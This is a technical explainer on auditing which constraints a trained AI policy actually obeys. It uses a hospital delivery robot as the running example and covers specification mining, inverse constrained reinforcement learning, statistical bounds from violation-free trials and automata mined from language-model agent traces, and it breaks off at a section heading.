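# Inferring the Unstated Constraints an AI Policy Obeys from Its Behavior

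## What it means for a trained system to obey a constraint

Programmers write out what a conventional program does, but a trained AI system gets its behavior from an algorithm that adjusts a large set of numbers until the system does well on examples or at a task. Nobody writes out the limits that the finished system will respect. Some of those limits match what the developers wanted, some are by-products of training, and some rules that the developers did write down have no effect. Constraint inference is the attempt to find out from a system's behavior which limits it respects. It has three main methods. Specification mining searches automatically for formal rules that hold in a set of recorded runs. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers constraints from the reward that an agent could have earned but passed up. Behavioral probing sends a model chosen inputs and infers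 its limits from the replies, without looking inside it.

All three treat something that did not happen as evidence. To see how strong such evidence is, suppose a robot delivers parcels in a hospital and, in six months of records, never enters Room 12. Does it obey a constraint against entering Room 12?

### The basic terms

At each step the robot is in some situation (its position, its load, the state of the doors) and takes some action. Its policy, in this report, is not a written company policy but the rule, usually a neural network, that determines its action in each situation. The policy is written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. A trace is the sequence of situations and actions in one recorded run, called a "trajectory" in papers on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Reward is a number r(s, a) that scores each step, for instance +10 for a delivered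 parcel and −1 for every minute on the road. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

A constraint is a set of actions or situations that a policy avoids even when they would serve its task. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) define it as a set of state-action pairs (s, a) that may not occur in any trace, and they build an algorithm for ICRL on this definition. A constraint can rule out a situation whatever the action (being in Room 12), an action whatever the situation (driving backwards), or any pair with a certain feature (wheels on a wet floor), and several constraints can be combined by pooling their pairs. If a one-way ramp leads only into Room 12, a robot that may not be in Room 12 may not take the ramp either. Scobee and Sastry add such dead ends to the constraint step by step until none remain.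 The region that a robot avoids in its traces can therefore be larger than the original constraint that explains the avoidance.

A constraint can be hard or soft. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers both with one formula, in which each step has a cost c(s, a) and the expected total cost of a run must not exceed a budget ε. Suppose each entry into Room 12 costs 1 and everything else costs 0. If ε = 0, the constraint is hard, because costs cannot be negative and so the average can be zero only if every possible run costs zero. If ε = 0.02, the constraint is soft, and the robot may enter once in fifty runs on average. A single run with five entries is then acceptable if 249 other runs have none. One recorded entry rules out the hard constraint but not the soft one, and a record with no entries is consistent with both.

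### Five explanations for an empty room

At least five explanations could account for the robot's six months without an entry, and several of them involve no constraint.

| Explanation | What it would look like in the hospital | What would rule it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No occasion | No delivery ever brings the robot near Room 12 | Deliveries that take it to the door |
| Inability | The door is too heavy for the robot's arm | The robot opens an identical door elsewhere |
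| Outside block | The door controller rejects the robot's requests | The robot stays out with the controller switched off |
| No incentive | The room is a dead end and nobody there wants parcels | The robot stays out when the room offers a shortcut |
| A limit in the policy | The network steers away from the door even when going in would pay | The robot goes in once the other four explanations are out of play |

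A rule is vacuous if it holds only because no occasion to break it arose. Six months of ordinary records will contain many vacuous rules, like one against entering a boiler room the robot never had reason to enter. A policy can also appear to obey a rule because something outside it blocks violations. Most deployed systems run inside a harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools and permissions and can block actions by itself. The traces can look the same whether the harness blocked an action or the policy abstained from it.

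The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright sorted out most of these cases for human agents in a chapter of *Norm and Action*, available as the Gifford Archives' *Act and Ability*. He distinguished forbearing to do something from merely not doing it. By his definition, an agent forbears an act on some occasion if and only if the agent can do it then and does not. This excludes cases where the occasion is missing, such as not opening a window that is already open, and cases where the ability is missing, such as not changing the weather. It also explains why a block differs from an inability, since hindering someone presupposes that they have the general ability and prevents success only on that occasion. If a door controller is blocking the entries, they may begin soon after it is switched off.

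Von Wright also lists progressively stronger senses, in which the agent knows that the act is possible, then also chooses not to do it, then also feels tempted to do it. An auditor cannot observe a robot's knowledge or choice, but temptation has an outward counterpart in the incentive to enter, meaning that entering would have earned more reward. The auditor can therefore use the weak definition, add the incentive and leave out the mental conditions. Under the resulting test, the robot obeys a constraint against Room 12 if it has the occasion, ability and incentive to enter, nothing external blocks it, and it still stays out when incidental details vary.

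Each condition removes one rival explanation, so the auditor has to arrange all of them at once. The auditor first confirms that the robot can pass through a doorway identical to Room 12's, then unlocks everything and sends the robot on a delivery for which the quickest route goes through Room 12 and saves two minutes. The auditor also checks the controller's log for rejected requests, then repeats the test with a different time of day, parcel, starting point and lighting. This variation guards against flukes, such as a shadow on the floor that the camera registers as a step, and helps show what the constraint is about. If the robot enters Room 12 after someone repaints its red door, and avoids Room 9 now that its door is red, the constraint was about red doors.

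Attempts to enter Room 12 matter as much as entries. Von Wright counts someone who tries and fails to do something within their ability as forbearing from it, though he notes that failed attempts could equally be treated as a separate category. A separate category is better for an audit, because a robot that pushes at the door for ten minutes without getting in has stayed out of Room 12 but shown no restraint.

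The weak point in the test is showing that the robot had an incentive to enter Room 12. To show this, the auditor needs a baseline, an account of what the robot would have done without the constraint. The baseline depends on a nominal reward, the reward the auditor assumes the robot is pursuing. Suppose the auditor believes the robot minimizes travel time, but its training rewarded smooth driving and Room 12 has a bumpy threshold. The robot then had no incentive to take the shortcut through the room, and the auditor will report a constraint that does not exist.

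### What a constraint is not

An objective can produce the same traces as a constraint. Suppose the robot has no ban on Room 12, only a penalty of 50 points for entering it. The robot stays out when the shortcut is worth 3 points but goes in when an urgent delivery makes the shortcut worth 60. No reward can justify breaking a hard constraint, which is why Scobee and Sastry find hard constraints a more natural way to express requirements such as not hitting pedestrians. The auditor can test for a penalty by making the shortcut worth more, but a penalty larger than any reward the tests can offer, such as a million points, will look like a hard constraint.

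Soft constraints are closer to penalties. Liu and colleagues rewrite the soft-constrained problem so that the agent maximizes r − λc, where the multiplier λ is the penalty per violation. In a fixed environment, a soft constraint therefore behaves much like a penalty of size λ, but the two differ when conditions change. If shortcuts become twice as valuable, a robot under a fixed penalty enters more often, whereas under a soft constraint the violation budget stays the same and λ has to rise. A deployed network does not solve the optimization again when conditions change, so in practice the auditor uses a cruder test of whether the robot enters more often as the reward for entering rises.

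Telling a constraint from a capability limit is harder, partly because some of the technical literature doesn't distinguish the two. Scobee and Sastry define constraints as behavior that their general model of the world allows but that would be "infeasible or prohibited" for the particular system. In their example, the general model allows a car to reach 500 km/h and accelerate at up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never accelerates above 4 m/s² because its engine is weak. Both limits count as constraints, and no trace shows the car exceeding either.

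That is a sensible choice for predicting or imitating the car, since a good prediction needs both limits. But an auditor wants to know when each limit will give way, and the two give way under different conditions. A stronger engine removes the acceleration limit without changing a law-abiding driver's top speed. An empty road with no police may remove the 100 km/h limit without changing how fast the car can accelerate. If the fleet's owner has fitted a speed governor, the 100 km/h limit is imposed from outside and lasts as long as the governor does. Similarly, a safety claim about an AI system that actually rests on incapacity no longer holds for the next, more capable version.

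A written rule is also different from an obeyed constraint. The hospital may have a document that bars robots from Room 12, but the policy may ignore it whenever going through the room is shorter. The policy may also avoid Room 9, which no document mentions, because the robot kept getting stuck there in training. The test for an obeyed constraint therefore doesn't depend on the document. Often the whole purpose of an audit is to compare the document with the constraints the policy obeys, but the comparison is informative only if the auditor has first identified those constraints independently.

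### Acting in accord with a rule and following it

Suppose the robot passes, and the auditor writes down "never enters Room 12". That sentence covers far more situations than anyone tested. A puzzle from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein shows how large the step is, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets it out with a sum. Imagine a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" she has always meant another function, quus:

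x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

If she meant quus, the right answer is 5. Every sum she has done fits both plus and quus. Kripke calls the suggestion wild and does not expect anyone to believe it, but he asks what fact about her makes it false. The sceptic grants her perfect memory and full access to her own past behavior and state of mind, and still claims that no such fact exists.

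A similar problem arises for the robot. If no test parcel weighed more than 20 kg, the traces fit "never enters Room 12" and "never enters Room 12 with a load under 20 kg" equally well. An auditor who thinks of this can test a heavier parcel, so the practical problem is milder than Kripke's. But there could always be another exception, such as for a particular date, a second robot in the corridor, or both, and no finite set of tests can rule them all out.

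A system can obey a rule merely by conforming to it, as falling bodies obey the law of gravity, or by following it, which requires the rule to play some part in producing the behavior. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, calls the first relation fitting, a matter of true description, and the second guiding, a matter of cause and effect. He imagines two systems of English grammar that pick out exactly the same sentences. Danish boys at one school learn English by the first system, boys at another learn it by the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned it. For guiding, Quine also requires that the speaker know the rule and be able to state it.

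An auditor needs the robot's behavior to accord with the rule in the situations that will actually come up, including those no one has tried. Accord in past traces is not enough, because the 20 kg variant has that too. Guidance in Quine's sense is more than the auditor needs, since the robot cannot state any rule and the patients in Room 12 are no worse off for that. Knowing the cause of the behavior would be good evidence of future accord, because untried cases are easier to predict from a known mechanism than from a list of tried ones. But an auditor could make the forecast without knowing the cause.

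Philosophers call accord across untried cases a disposition. A glass is fragile if it would shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. One reply to Kripke holds that meaning plus is being disposed to answer with the sum, and meaning quus is being disposed to answer with the quum. On this view, obeying the constraint against Room 12 is simply being disposed to stay out. The reply suits an auditor well, because tests sample dispositions.

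A theory that derives what a speaker means from her dispositions has trouble accounting for mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker who regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. Most people would say that she means plus and gets it wrong. Under that theory, she means some other function and gets it right. The same problem arises if the robot enters Room 12 whenever low sun hits the door, because glare hides the number. Its dispositions are the same whether it obeys "never enter Room 12" and misreads the door, or obeys "never enter Room 12 unless there is glare".

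The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) discusses Jared Warren's attempt to repair the dispositional account by counting only stable dispositions in normal situations, when nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, interferes with the speaker's thinking. The entry's objection is that someone who means a quus-like function may also answer with the sum in every normal situation. To exclude her, the definition of "normal" would have to mention what she means, which is what the account was supposed to explain.

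An auditor can avoid much of this dispute. Kripke needs a fact about the speaker that makes some of her answers wrong, but the standard for the hospital robot comes from what the hospital wants. The auditor can therefore report the disposition with its exception ("stays out, except in glare") without deciding whether to call the exception a mistake. Calling glare abnormal and dropping those runs from the report would be the worst option, because glare will recur. The distinction does matter for repairs, since a robot that misreads the door needs a better camera, while one that has learned an exception needs more training.

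Simon Blackburn, in a reply that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, points out that even a glass has dispositions nobody could ever test, such as the disposition to break on Alpha Centauri. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass would still be the same kind of object there, whereas a person who could add unimaginably large numbers would need a brain the size of the universe and would no longer be the same kind of being. This distinction is useful for audits. Old findings about a robot are at least relevant after it moves to another hospital, because its policy is the same, but after another round of training they describe its previous policy rather than its current one.

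Within a single policy, choosing between "never enters Room 12" and the 20 kg variant depends on a preference for the simpler description. David Lewis defended that preference as the right answer to Kripke, arguing that quus is worse than plus "by a disjunction" and so is less eligible to be what someone means. Boghossian doubts that the notion of naturalness behind this argument applies to mathematical functions. For a trained network, preferring the simpler description amounts to a prediction about how training generalizes. That prediction is probably reliable for exceptions as arbitrary as a 20 kg threshold that played no role in training, but unreliable if training gave the robot some reason to treat heavy loads differently.

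### What zero violations show

Statistics offers a way to put a number on a clean record without choosing among descriptions. Suppose the auditor runs n independent trials, each with the same unknown probability p that the robot enters Room 12. The chance of seeing no entries at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean series would be a remarkable coincidence. Draw the line at a coincidence of 5 percent and solve for p:

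(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 95 percent confidence, the violation rate is at most this value. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

| Clean trials | Exact bound | 3/n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

The formula is familiar in medicine. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives it for small drug trials in which no patient suffers the side effect in question, and warns against inferring from limited data that a treatment is harmless. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the 3/n version, for n above 30, to surgeons who report series of operations without complications. The formula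 also gives the number of trials a test needs. To show with 95 percent confidence that the robot enters on fewer than one occasion in a thousand, an auditor needs 2,995 clean trials. No number of trials brings the bound to zero, so a clean record can never establish a hard constraint and can only lower the maximum budget of a soft constraint that might be there instead.

"With 95 percent confidence" describes the procedure. If the true violation rate were above the bound, a series of this length with no violations would occur less than 5 percent of the time. This holds only if the trials meet the derivation's assumptions.

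A run counts as a trial only if the robot had the opportunity, the ability and an incentive to enter, and nothing blocked it. If only 20 of 10,000 recorded runs offered the shortcut, n is 20 and the bound is about 14 percent. The trials must also be independent. Three hundred repetitions of one layout with one parcel are close to a single trial, and are exactly one if the policy is deterministic.

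The trials must also come from the same mix of situations the robot will meet at work, because p is an average over that mix. Suppose one delivery in a thousand weighs more than 20 kg, and the robot enters Room 12 on every such delivery and no others. The true violation rate is then 0.1 percent, and a random series of 300 trials will contain no violations about three times in four. The auditor's bound of 1 percent is correct, but anyone who knows about the weight and wants the robot in Room 12 can raise the rate to 100 percent by sending only deliveries over 20 kg.

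## Specification mining: rules that hold in recorded behavior

The tests for Room 12 require a live robot and an auditor who can lock and unlock doors. Specification mining can work from a log alone, which is often all the auditor has. The technique comes from software verification, where engineers need a precise specification to check a system against. Neider and Roy (2025) say in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* that writing one by hand is tedious and error-prone.

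Suppose the hospital wants to know whether its robot rings before entering a ward, and the log holds three runs:

1. pickup, ring, enter, deliver, dock
2. pickup, ring, ring, enter, deliver, dock
3. pickup, deliver, dock

In run 2 nobody answered the first ring. In run 3 the robot handed the parcel over in the corridor.

Many miners write their rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". "Always", written G, means that something holds at every step. For example, G(pickup → F dock) means that after every pickup the robot eventually (F) docks, and all three runs satisfy it. "Never enter" is written G ¬enter, and only run 3 satisfies it. "Until" is written U, and ¬enter U ring requires a ring at some step and no entry at any earlier step. Runs 1 and 2 satisfy this formula, but run 3 doesn't because it has no ring. The hospital's intended rule uses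 "weak until" (W), which also accepts a run with no entry at all. All three runs satisfy ¬enter W ring. A miner that only had U would reject the rule because of run 3, even though the robot did nothing wrong in that run.

### Filling in templates

The simplest miners start from a template, a rule with blanks, such as "no ___ until ___" (in the weak sense). Five kinds of event and two blanks give 5 × 4 = 20 candidate rules. The miner checks each candidate against each run and deletes it at the first violation. For instance, it deletes "no entry until a delivery" when it checks run 1. Six candidates survive the three runs: pickup comes before each of the other four events, ringing comes before entry, and delivery comes before docking.

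Daikon, a tool for ordinary programs, works this way on the values of variables, using templates such as "x is never zero" or "x is at most y". Neider and Roy describe temporal templates whose blanks stand for events, and others whose blanks can stand for operators or whole subformulas.

Template mining takes little compute and its output is easy to read, but it can only find rules whose form someone thought of in advance. It also doesn't distinguish restraint from the rival explanations in the previous section. Of the six rules that survived, "no delivery until a pickup" holds because the robot can't deliver a parcel it doesn't have. Only "no entry until a ring" looks like a limit in the policy, and a person has to recognize the difference.

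### Separating good runs from bad ones

A second family of miners does not use a fixed template. The user supplies good and bad traces, and the miner looks for the smallest formula that every good trace satisfies and every bad trace violates. Neider and Roy measure size by the number of distinct subformulas. Without a size limit the task is trivial, because a long enough formula can list the differences between the examples.

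One influential method searches for a separating formula one size at a time, starting from size 1. For each size, it builds a set of true-or-false conditions that has a solution exactly when a separating formula of that size exists. Some conditions describe the structure of a legal formula, and others specify whether the formula must be true or false on each trace. An off-the-shelf solver looks for a solution, and the first size that has one gives a smallest formula. Faster tools usually give up the guarantee of minimality. To handle noisy labels, some methods let the formula misclassify a small share of the traces, which would also suit soft constraints.

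The smallest formula may not be the right one. Suppose run 4 (pickup, enter, deliver, dock) is a bad run. "No entry until a ring" separates it from the first three runs and has size 4. But "the second event is not an entry" also separates them and has size 3, so the miner selects it. A robot that waited one step and then entered without ringing would satisfy that formula.

*Mining Beyond the Bools* (Kouteili, Fishell et al., 2026) shows the same thing happening in FrozenLake, a toy grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. From two successful and two failed runs, the miner correctly inferred that the agent must eventually reach the goal, but also inferred that it must never move upwards. A controller built from these rules walked straight down into a hole. With that failure added to the data, the miner inferred that the agent must avoid the first two holes. The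 next controller fell into the third hole, and the miner found the correct rule only after that. Each correction needed a new failure from a running system, which an auditor with a fixed log can't get.

The labels pose a more basic problem for constraint inference. If run 4 came from the same robot, then the robot does not obey "no entry until a ring", however well that formula separates good runs from bad ones. The formula describes what the hospital wants. Every recorded run, successful or not, is a positive example of what the policy does. A negative example for the auditor would be a run that the policy would never produce, so no log of the policy can contain one.

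Neider and Roy note that with only positive examples, the smallest consistent formula is "true", which permits everything. One remedy they survey is to set a maximum size and look for the most specific consistent formula within it, meaning that no other consistent formula within the limit is strictly tighter. The result then depends on the size limit the analyst chose.

### Merging states

The third form of mining produces an automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows, each labeled with an event. A run is legal if its events match the labels along a path from the start. The miner first builds a prefix tree, with a separate state for every distinct beginning of a run. The three good runs give 12 states, and the tree permits exactly those runs and their beginnings. The miner then merges states that it classifies as equivalent. One simple rule merges all states reached by the same event,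 which leaves six states here, the start and one for each event.

The miner generalizes by merging states. Run 2 contains a ring after a ring, so the merged automaton has a loop and permits any number of rings. It still forbids entering straight after a pickup, because no run did that. With no merging, the automaton would permit only the recorded runs, and with every state merged into one, it would permit any sequence, yet all three automata fit the log perfectly.

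### Why more of the same data may not help

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that this ambiguity can survive unlimited data. In Gold's setting, a learner receives one piece of information at a time about an unknown language (a set of strings, or here a set of permitted runs) and guesses the language after each piece. The learner succeeds if, after some finite time, its guesses are correct and never change. The data can come from a "text", which presents every string in the language at least once, in any order, or from an "informant", which also presents strings labeled as outside the language. Gold found that a large class of languages is learnable from an informant, but that even the class of regular languages, those described by finite automata, is not learnable from a text.

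The general result, as *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* states it, covers any class that includes all finite languages and at least one infinite one. To see why, suppose the ringing robot obeys either a cap of n rings, for some unknown n, or no cap. An adversary first shows only runs with one ring. A learner that can identify every cap must eventually guess "at most one". The adversary then adds runs with two rings until the guess becomes "at most two", and continues in this way forever. Every possible run eventually appears, so this is a valid text for the robot with no cap, yet the learner never settles on a guess. If a learner instead guesses "no cap" from the outset and there is a cap, no observed run will ever contradict the guess. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) makes the general point that positive examples never contradict a guess that is too broad.

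Gold's result depends on allowing an adversarial order of examples. *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (2010) proves that if the examples are instead independent random samples from a fixed, computable distribution, an algorithm exists that eventually identifies the exact distribution, and with it the language. Random sampling makes absence informative, since anything with positive probability will eventually appear. The theorem is of limited use to an auditor, because there is no signal that the learner has reached the right answer, and the distribution it identifies is the one that produced the log. If the hospital always answers by the second ring, the learner will correctly rule out runs with three rings, even though the robot may have no cap on the number of rings.

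### Asking instead of watching

Dana Angluin's learner can ask two kinds of question. In a membership query, it asks whether a particular string belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete hypothesis and receives either "yes" or a counterexample, a string that the hypothesis classifies incorrectly.

Angluin's algorithm L* uses membership queries to work out which histories lead to the same state. It treats two histories as equivalent until it finds a continuation that is permitted after only one of them. For example, it treats "pickup" and "pickup, ring" as equivalent until it tries "enter" after each and finds that only the second permits it. Once the states are consistent, L* builds an automaton and submits it as an equivalence query. Any counterexample reveals a distinction that the automaton missed, and L* repeats the process. The University of Oxford's *Exactly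 Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* presents L* as an exact learner. The number of queries it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

The counterexamples get around Gold's result because they refute any hypothesis that is too broad. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) reports that equivalence queries match Gold's learning from both positive and negative examples. Membership queries alone are not enough because infinitely many regular languages agree with any finite set of answers, as lecture notes from the University of Warsaw point out.

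For a trained policy, membership queries are fairly easy to answer. The auditor stages the situation, usually in a simulator, and watches what the policy does. If the policy acts at random, one run isn't enough, and the auditor has to estimate frequencies over many runs. Nobody can answer the equivalence query, since anyone who knew the policy's true automaton would not need to learn it. Auditors test the hypothesis instead. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026) uses a random walk over inputs to search for disagreements between the hypothesis and the system. Another common method steers the system to a chosen state of the hypothesis and continues at random from there.

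This weakens the guarantee. According to *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026), the learned model is equivalent to the system on all the input sequences that the learner and the tester tried. If a rule fails only after forty specific steps, a random walk will probably miss the failure, and n random tests without a violation only bound the violation rate at about 3/n, as described in the previous section. An equivalence test of any accuracy also needs new traces from a live system, according to *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026), so an auditor who has only a log still faces Gold's result.

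### Automata from language-model agents

The hospital log used five clear event names, but an AI agent built on a language model leaves a record of shell commands, tool calls and pages of text. Someone must decide which of these steps count as the same event before mining the record for rules.

Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) tried *ATLAS* on an agent that looks for security holes. ATLAS uses a language model to label the agent's recorded runs in three passes. The model first reads all the runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and for what the agent observed in response. It then merges categories that mean the same thing. Finally, it labels every step of every run with the resulting categories. For example, it can label the command that lists a user's administrator rights as a step that discovers something exploitable.

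Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, label steps by fixed rules instead. The label is usually the name of the tool that the agent called or, if no tool was called, the speaker's role and the type of message. However steps are labeled, the labels limit which constraints the miner can find. One of their coding datasets has nine labels, including "bash", which covers any shell command. No automaton over those labels can show that an agent lists files freely but never deletes them.

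Their study is the largest test so far of automaton mining on such agents. It covers twelve public datasets, with 184 to 8,337 traces each, from coding, web browsing, desktop and phone use, customer service and safety testing. It uses the method described above, which builds a prefix tree, merges all states that follow the same event, and then drops rare transitions (arrows). The method takes at most about a tenth of a second.

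The automata have 7 to 43 states because the merge rule always gives one state per label plus a start state, and the datasets have 6 to 42 labels. In tests, these small automata could replay at least 99.7 percent of the steps in held-out traces on average. They also rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9 percent of real traces whose steps Cho and colleagues had shuffled.

Older algorithms produced the two extremes that Gold's result suggests. Without negative examples, on every dataset, one merged all the states into a single state that permits everything. Another barely merged any states and ended with 59,510 on a coding dataset where the new method needed 25.

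Since each state records only the latest event, the automaton can express only rules about neighboring steps. Suppose the hospital robot has a "wait" event that can follow either a pickup or a ring. After one run with "ring, wait, enter", the automaton also permits "pickup, wait, enter", so it no longer captures the ringing rule. This weakness matters because an agent would break a rule of the form "no B until A" by skipping a required step. When Cho and colleagues deleted a single step from telecom customer-service traces, the automaton rejected only 61 percent of the altered traces.

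Replay also predicted failure no better than chance. More detailed features, such as how often a run visits each state and how surprising its transitions are, did much better. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, they scored 0.94 on the telecom data and 0.89 on the one dataset with safety labels. Good and bad runs mostly use the same transitions at different frequencies, so knowing which transitions are permitted does little to distinguish them.

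### How many traces a rare action needs

Cho and colleagues also prove how many traces suffice for the automaton to contain every transition. Suppose there are r transitions, and each occurs in a given trace with probability at least p. The chance that a particular one is missing from N independent traces is at most (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). The chance that any of the r is missing is then at most r·e^(−pN). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

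N ≥ (1/p) · ln(r/δ).

One of the coding datasets has r = 51 transitions. With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, N is 100 × ln(1,020), or about 693 traces. The number of transitions has little effect on N because it is inside the logarithm, but N is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest transition.

| Rarest transition occurs in | Traces to see all 51 once | Traces to see all 51 twice |
| --- | --- | --- |
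| 1 run in 100 | 693 | about 930 |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 6,928 | about 9,300 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 69,276 | about 93,000 |
| 1 run in 1,000,000 | 6.9 million | about 9.3 million |

Observing a one-in-a-million action takes more than 800 times as many traces as the largest of the twelve datasets contains. Until the action appears in a trace, the automaton represents it as something the agent never does. The bound also assumes that traces are independent. Cho and colleagues found that dependence between real traces raises the number needed by about 11 percent on average.

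The last column accounts for the filter, the method's final step, which deletes any transition that occurred exactly once in the whole log unless it is the only way out of its state. The proof requires each transition to appear only once, but a transition that occurs at most once per run must appear in two runs to be sure of surviving the filter. This raises the requirement by about a third.

Filtering out events that occur only once is reasonable for someone who wants a clean picture of typical behavior, but it is dangerous for an audit, because a single recorded violation refutes a hard constraint. In the hospital log, the filter would delete the direct step from pickup to delivery, which occurs only in run 3, and in the resulting automaton the robot would always ring before delivering. Similarly, a violation that happens in one run in a thousand has about a 20 percent chance of never occurring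 in the coding dataset's 1,600 training traces and about a 32 percent chance of occurring exactly once, so more often than not the finished automaton would omit it. An auditor who uses this method should switch the filter off, or read the list of deleted transitions first.

### Rules that belong to the harness

Three of the datasets come from tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark on which four 2025 language models did the same tasks. Cho and colleagues built one automaton from all four models' traces, and it replayed each model's runs perfectly. They take this as evidence that the harness shapes the structure of behavior more than the model does.

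The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the automaton was built from traces of every model. A better test is to build it from one model's traces and replay another's. The average scores in that test were 0.962 on the airline tasks, 0.972 on retail and 0.990 on telecom, which suggests that the models differ, but not by much.

A mined rule can reflect the benchmark's design rather than the model's policy. In the airline automaton, the only legal step after the agent sends a text message is a message from the user, because the benchmark requires the user to respond before the agent can call a tool. An auditor might record this as "the agent never calls a tool until the customer has replied", which makes it sound like considerate restraint. Any model would appear to obey this rule, and it could disappear in a harness that lets agents act while they wait.

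Agreement between models does not by itself prove that the harness is responsible for a rule. Three of the four models came from OpenAI, and models with similar training may share behaviors that would appear in any harness. Cho and colleagues varied the model and kept the harness fixed. To settle whether the harness causes a particular rule, researchers would need to do the reverse and run the same model in a harness that permits the forbidden step.

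### Vacuous rules

Suppose the hospital's log format also has an event for a fire alarm, and no alarm has ever sounded. Then "whenever the alarm sounds, the robot eventually docks" and "whenever the alarm sounds, the robot never docks again" both hold vacuously in every run, and a template miner will report both. A simple precaution is to discard any rule whose "whenever" condition never came true in the logs.

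*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) measures how often policies satisfy rules that people wrote on purpose even though part of the rule made no difference. The study trained policies in small simulated worlds and checked each part of a temporal-logic specification. In its version of FrozenLake, a policy must reach the goal, avoid the holes, and, if it steps on an activation square, visit a reset square later. To test the third requirement on a successful run, Bacchiani supposes that resetting is impossible, which turns the requirement into "never step on an activation square". If the run still satisfies the specification, it never stepped on an activation square and so never needed a reset. A policy's vacuity score is the share of its successful runs for which this is true.

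Two eight-step paths to the goal score equally well on every metric people normally report, but one uses the reset clause and the other avoids the activation square. The kind of path a policy learned depended partly on its reward. Bacchiani found that, compared with other equally successful policies, those rewarded only for satisfying the whole specification at the end had vacuity scores 0.24 higher on average, while those also rewarded for progress toward it had scores 0.17 lower.

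In Taxi, another toy world, a maintenance warning obliges the taxi to visit a certain location. Every trained policy avoided triggering the warning, so they all satisfied the rule without it ever requiring a visit. By contrast, a water-tank controller's rules about switching modes were always in use, because its dynamics force it to switch.

Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, retraining the policy and comparing the results can fail to show whether the clause shaped the original policy. A policy that always satisfies the stronger rule also satisfies the weaker one, so the same policy can be best under both, and any difference after retraining may be due to chance. Of 4,526 places where a clause could be weakened in 173 published specifications, only 631 passed even the basic checks for such an experiment.

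These were written rules. Mined rules are probably more likely to be vacuous, because a miner selects rules that nothing in the log broke. But a vacuous rule can help identify a real one. The taxi data can't support "after a warning, the taxi visits the location", but they do suggest "the taxi never triggers a warning", which is itself a candidate constraint.

Whether the rule is a constraint depends on what a policy would have gained by triggering the warning. In a third environment, an office, a clause forbids walking into decorations, and every policy obeyed it. The map let the policies go around the decorations without losing anything. They had many opportunities to break the rule, but counting those opportunities would not have shown that they had nothing to gain by breaking it.

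## Inverse constrained reinforcement learning: constraints inferred from reward passed up

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) accounts for what an agent stood to gain by breaking a rule, as well as its opportunities to break it. Suppose a shortcut would have saved the hospital robot two minutes on every delivery. If the robot is good at saving time but never took the shortcut, a constraint probably ruled it out.

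Scobee and Sastry credit this reasoning to Chou, Berenson and Ozay, who in 2018 sampled runs that would have earned more than the recorded ones. Anything those runs passed through and the recorded runs avoided was a candidate for the constraint. Zhang, Chou and Chiu prove an exact version in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026). If an agent earns as much as its constraint permits, then at any point in one of its runs, every alternative from there that would have earned more, even when followed by the best legal continuation, must break the constraint at some step. Otherwise the agent could have taken that alternative, and its own run would not have been the best one available.

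The proof doesn't show which step of the shortcut is forbidden. If the shortcut runs along a corridor and then through a room, the ban could be on either. The proof also assumes that the agent optimizes perfectly and that the auditor knows the reward. Real agents don't optimize perfectly, so most methods estimate the probability of a constraint instead of concluding that it must exist.

### The constrained decision problem

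Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next situation depends only on the current situation and action. A discount factor γ, at most 1, gives later rewards less weight. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a) and a threshold ε, the budget from the first section. The agent's problem is then to find the policy that

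maximizes E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε,

where E is the average over the runs that the policy produces and the sums are over the steps t of a run.

Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning takes a reward r, a cost c and a threshold ε and produces a policy, whereas ICRL takes r, ε and the policy's traces and infers c. Fixing ε in advance doesn't limit which constraints ICRL can infer, because doubling both the cost and the threshold leaves the constraint unchanged. Fixing r is a much stronger assumption. Researchers make it because many combinations of reward and constraint would explain the same traces, a problem discussed in the next section.

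### Which constraint makes the traces most probable

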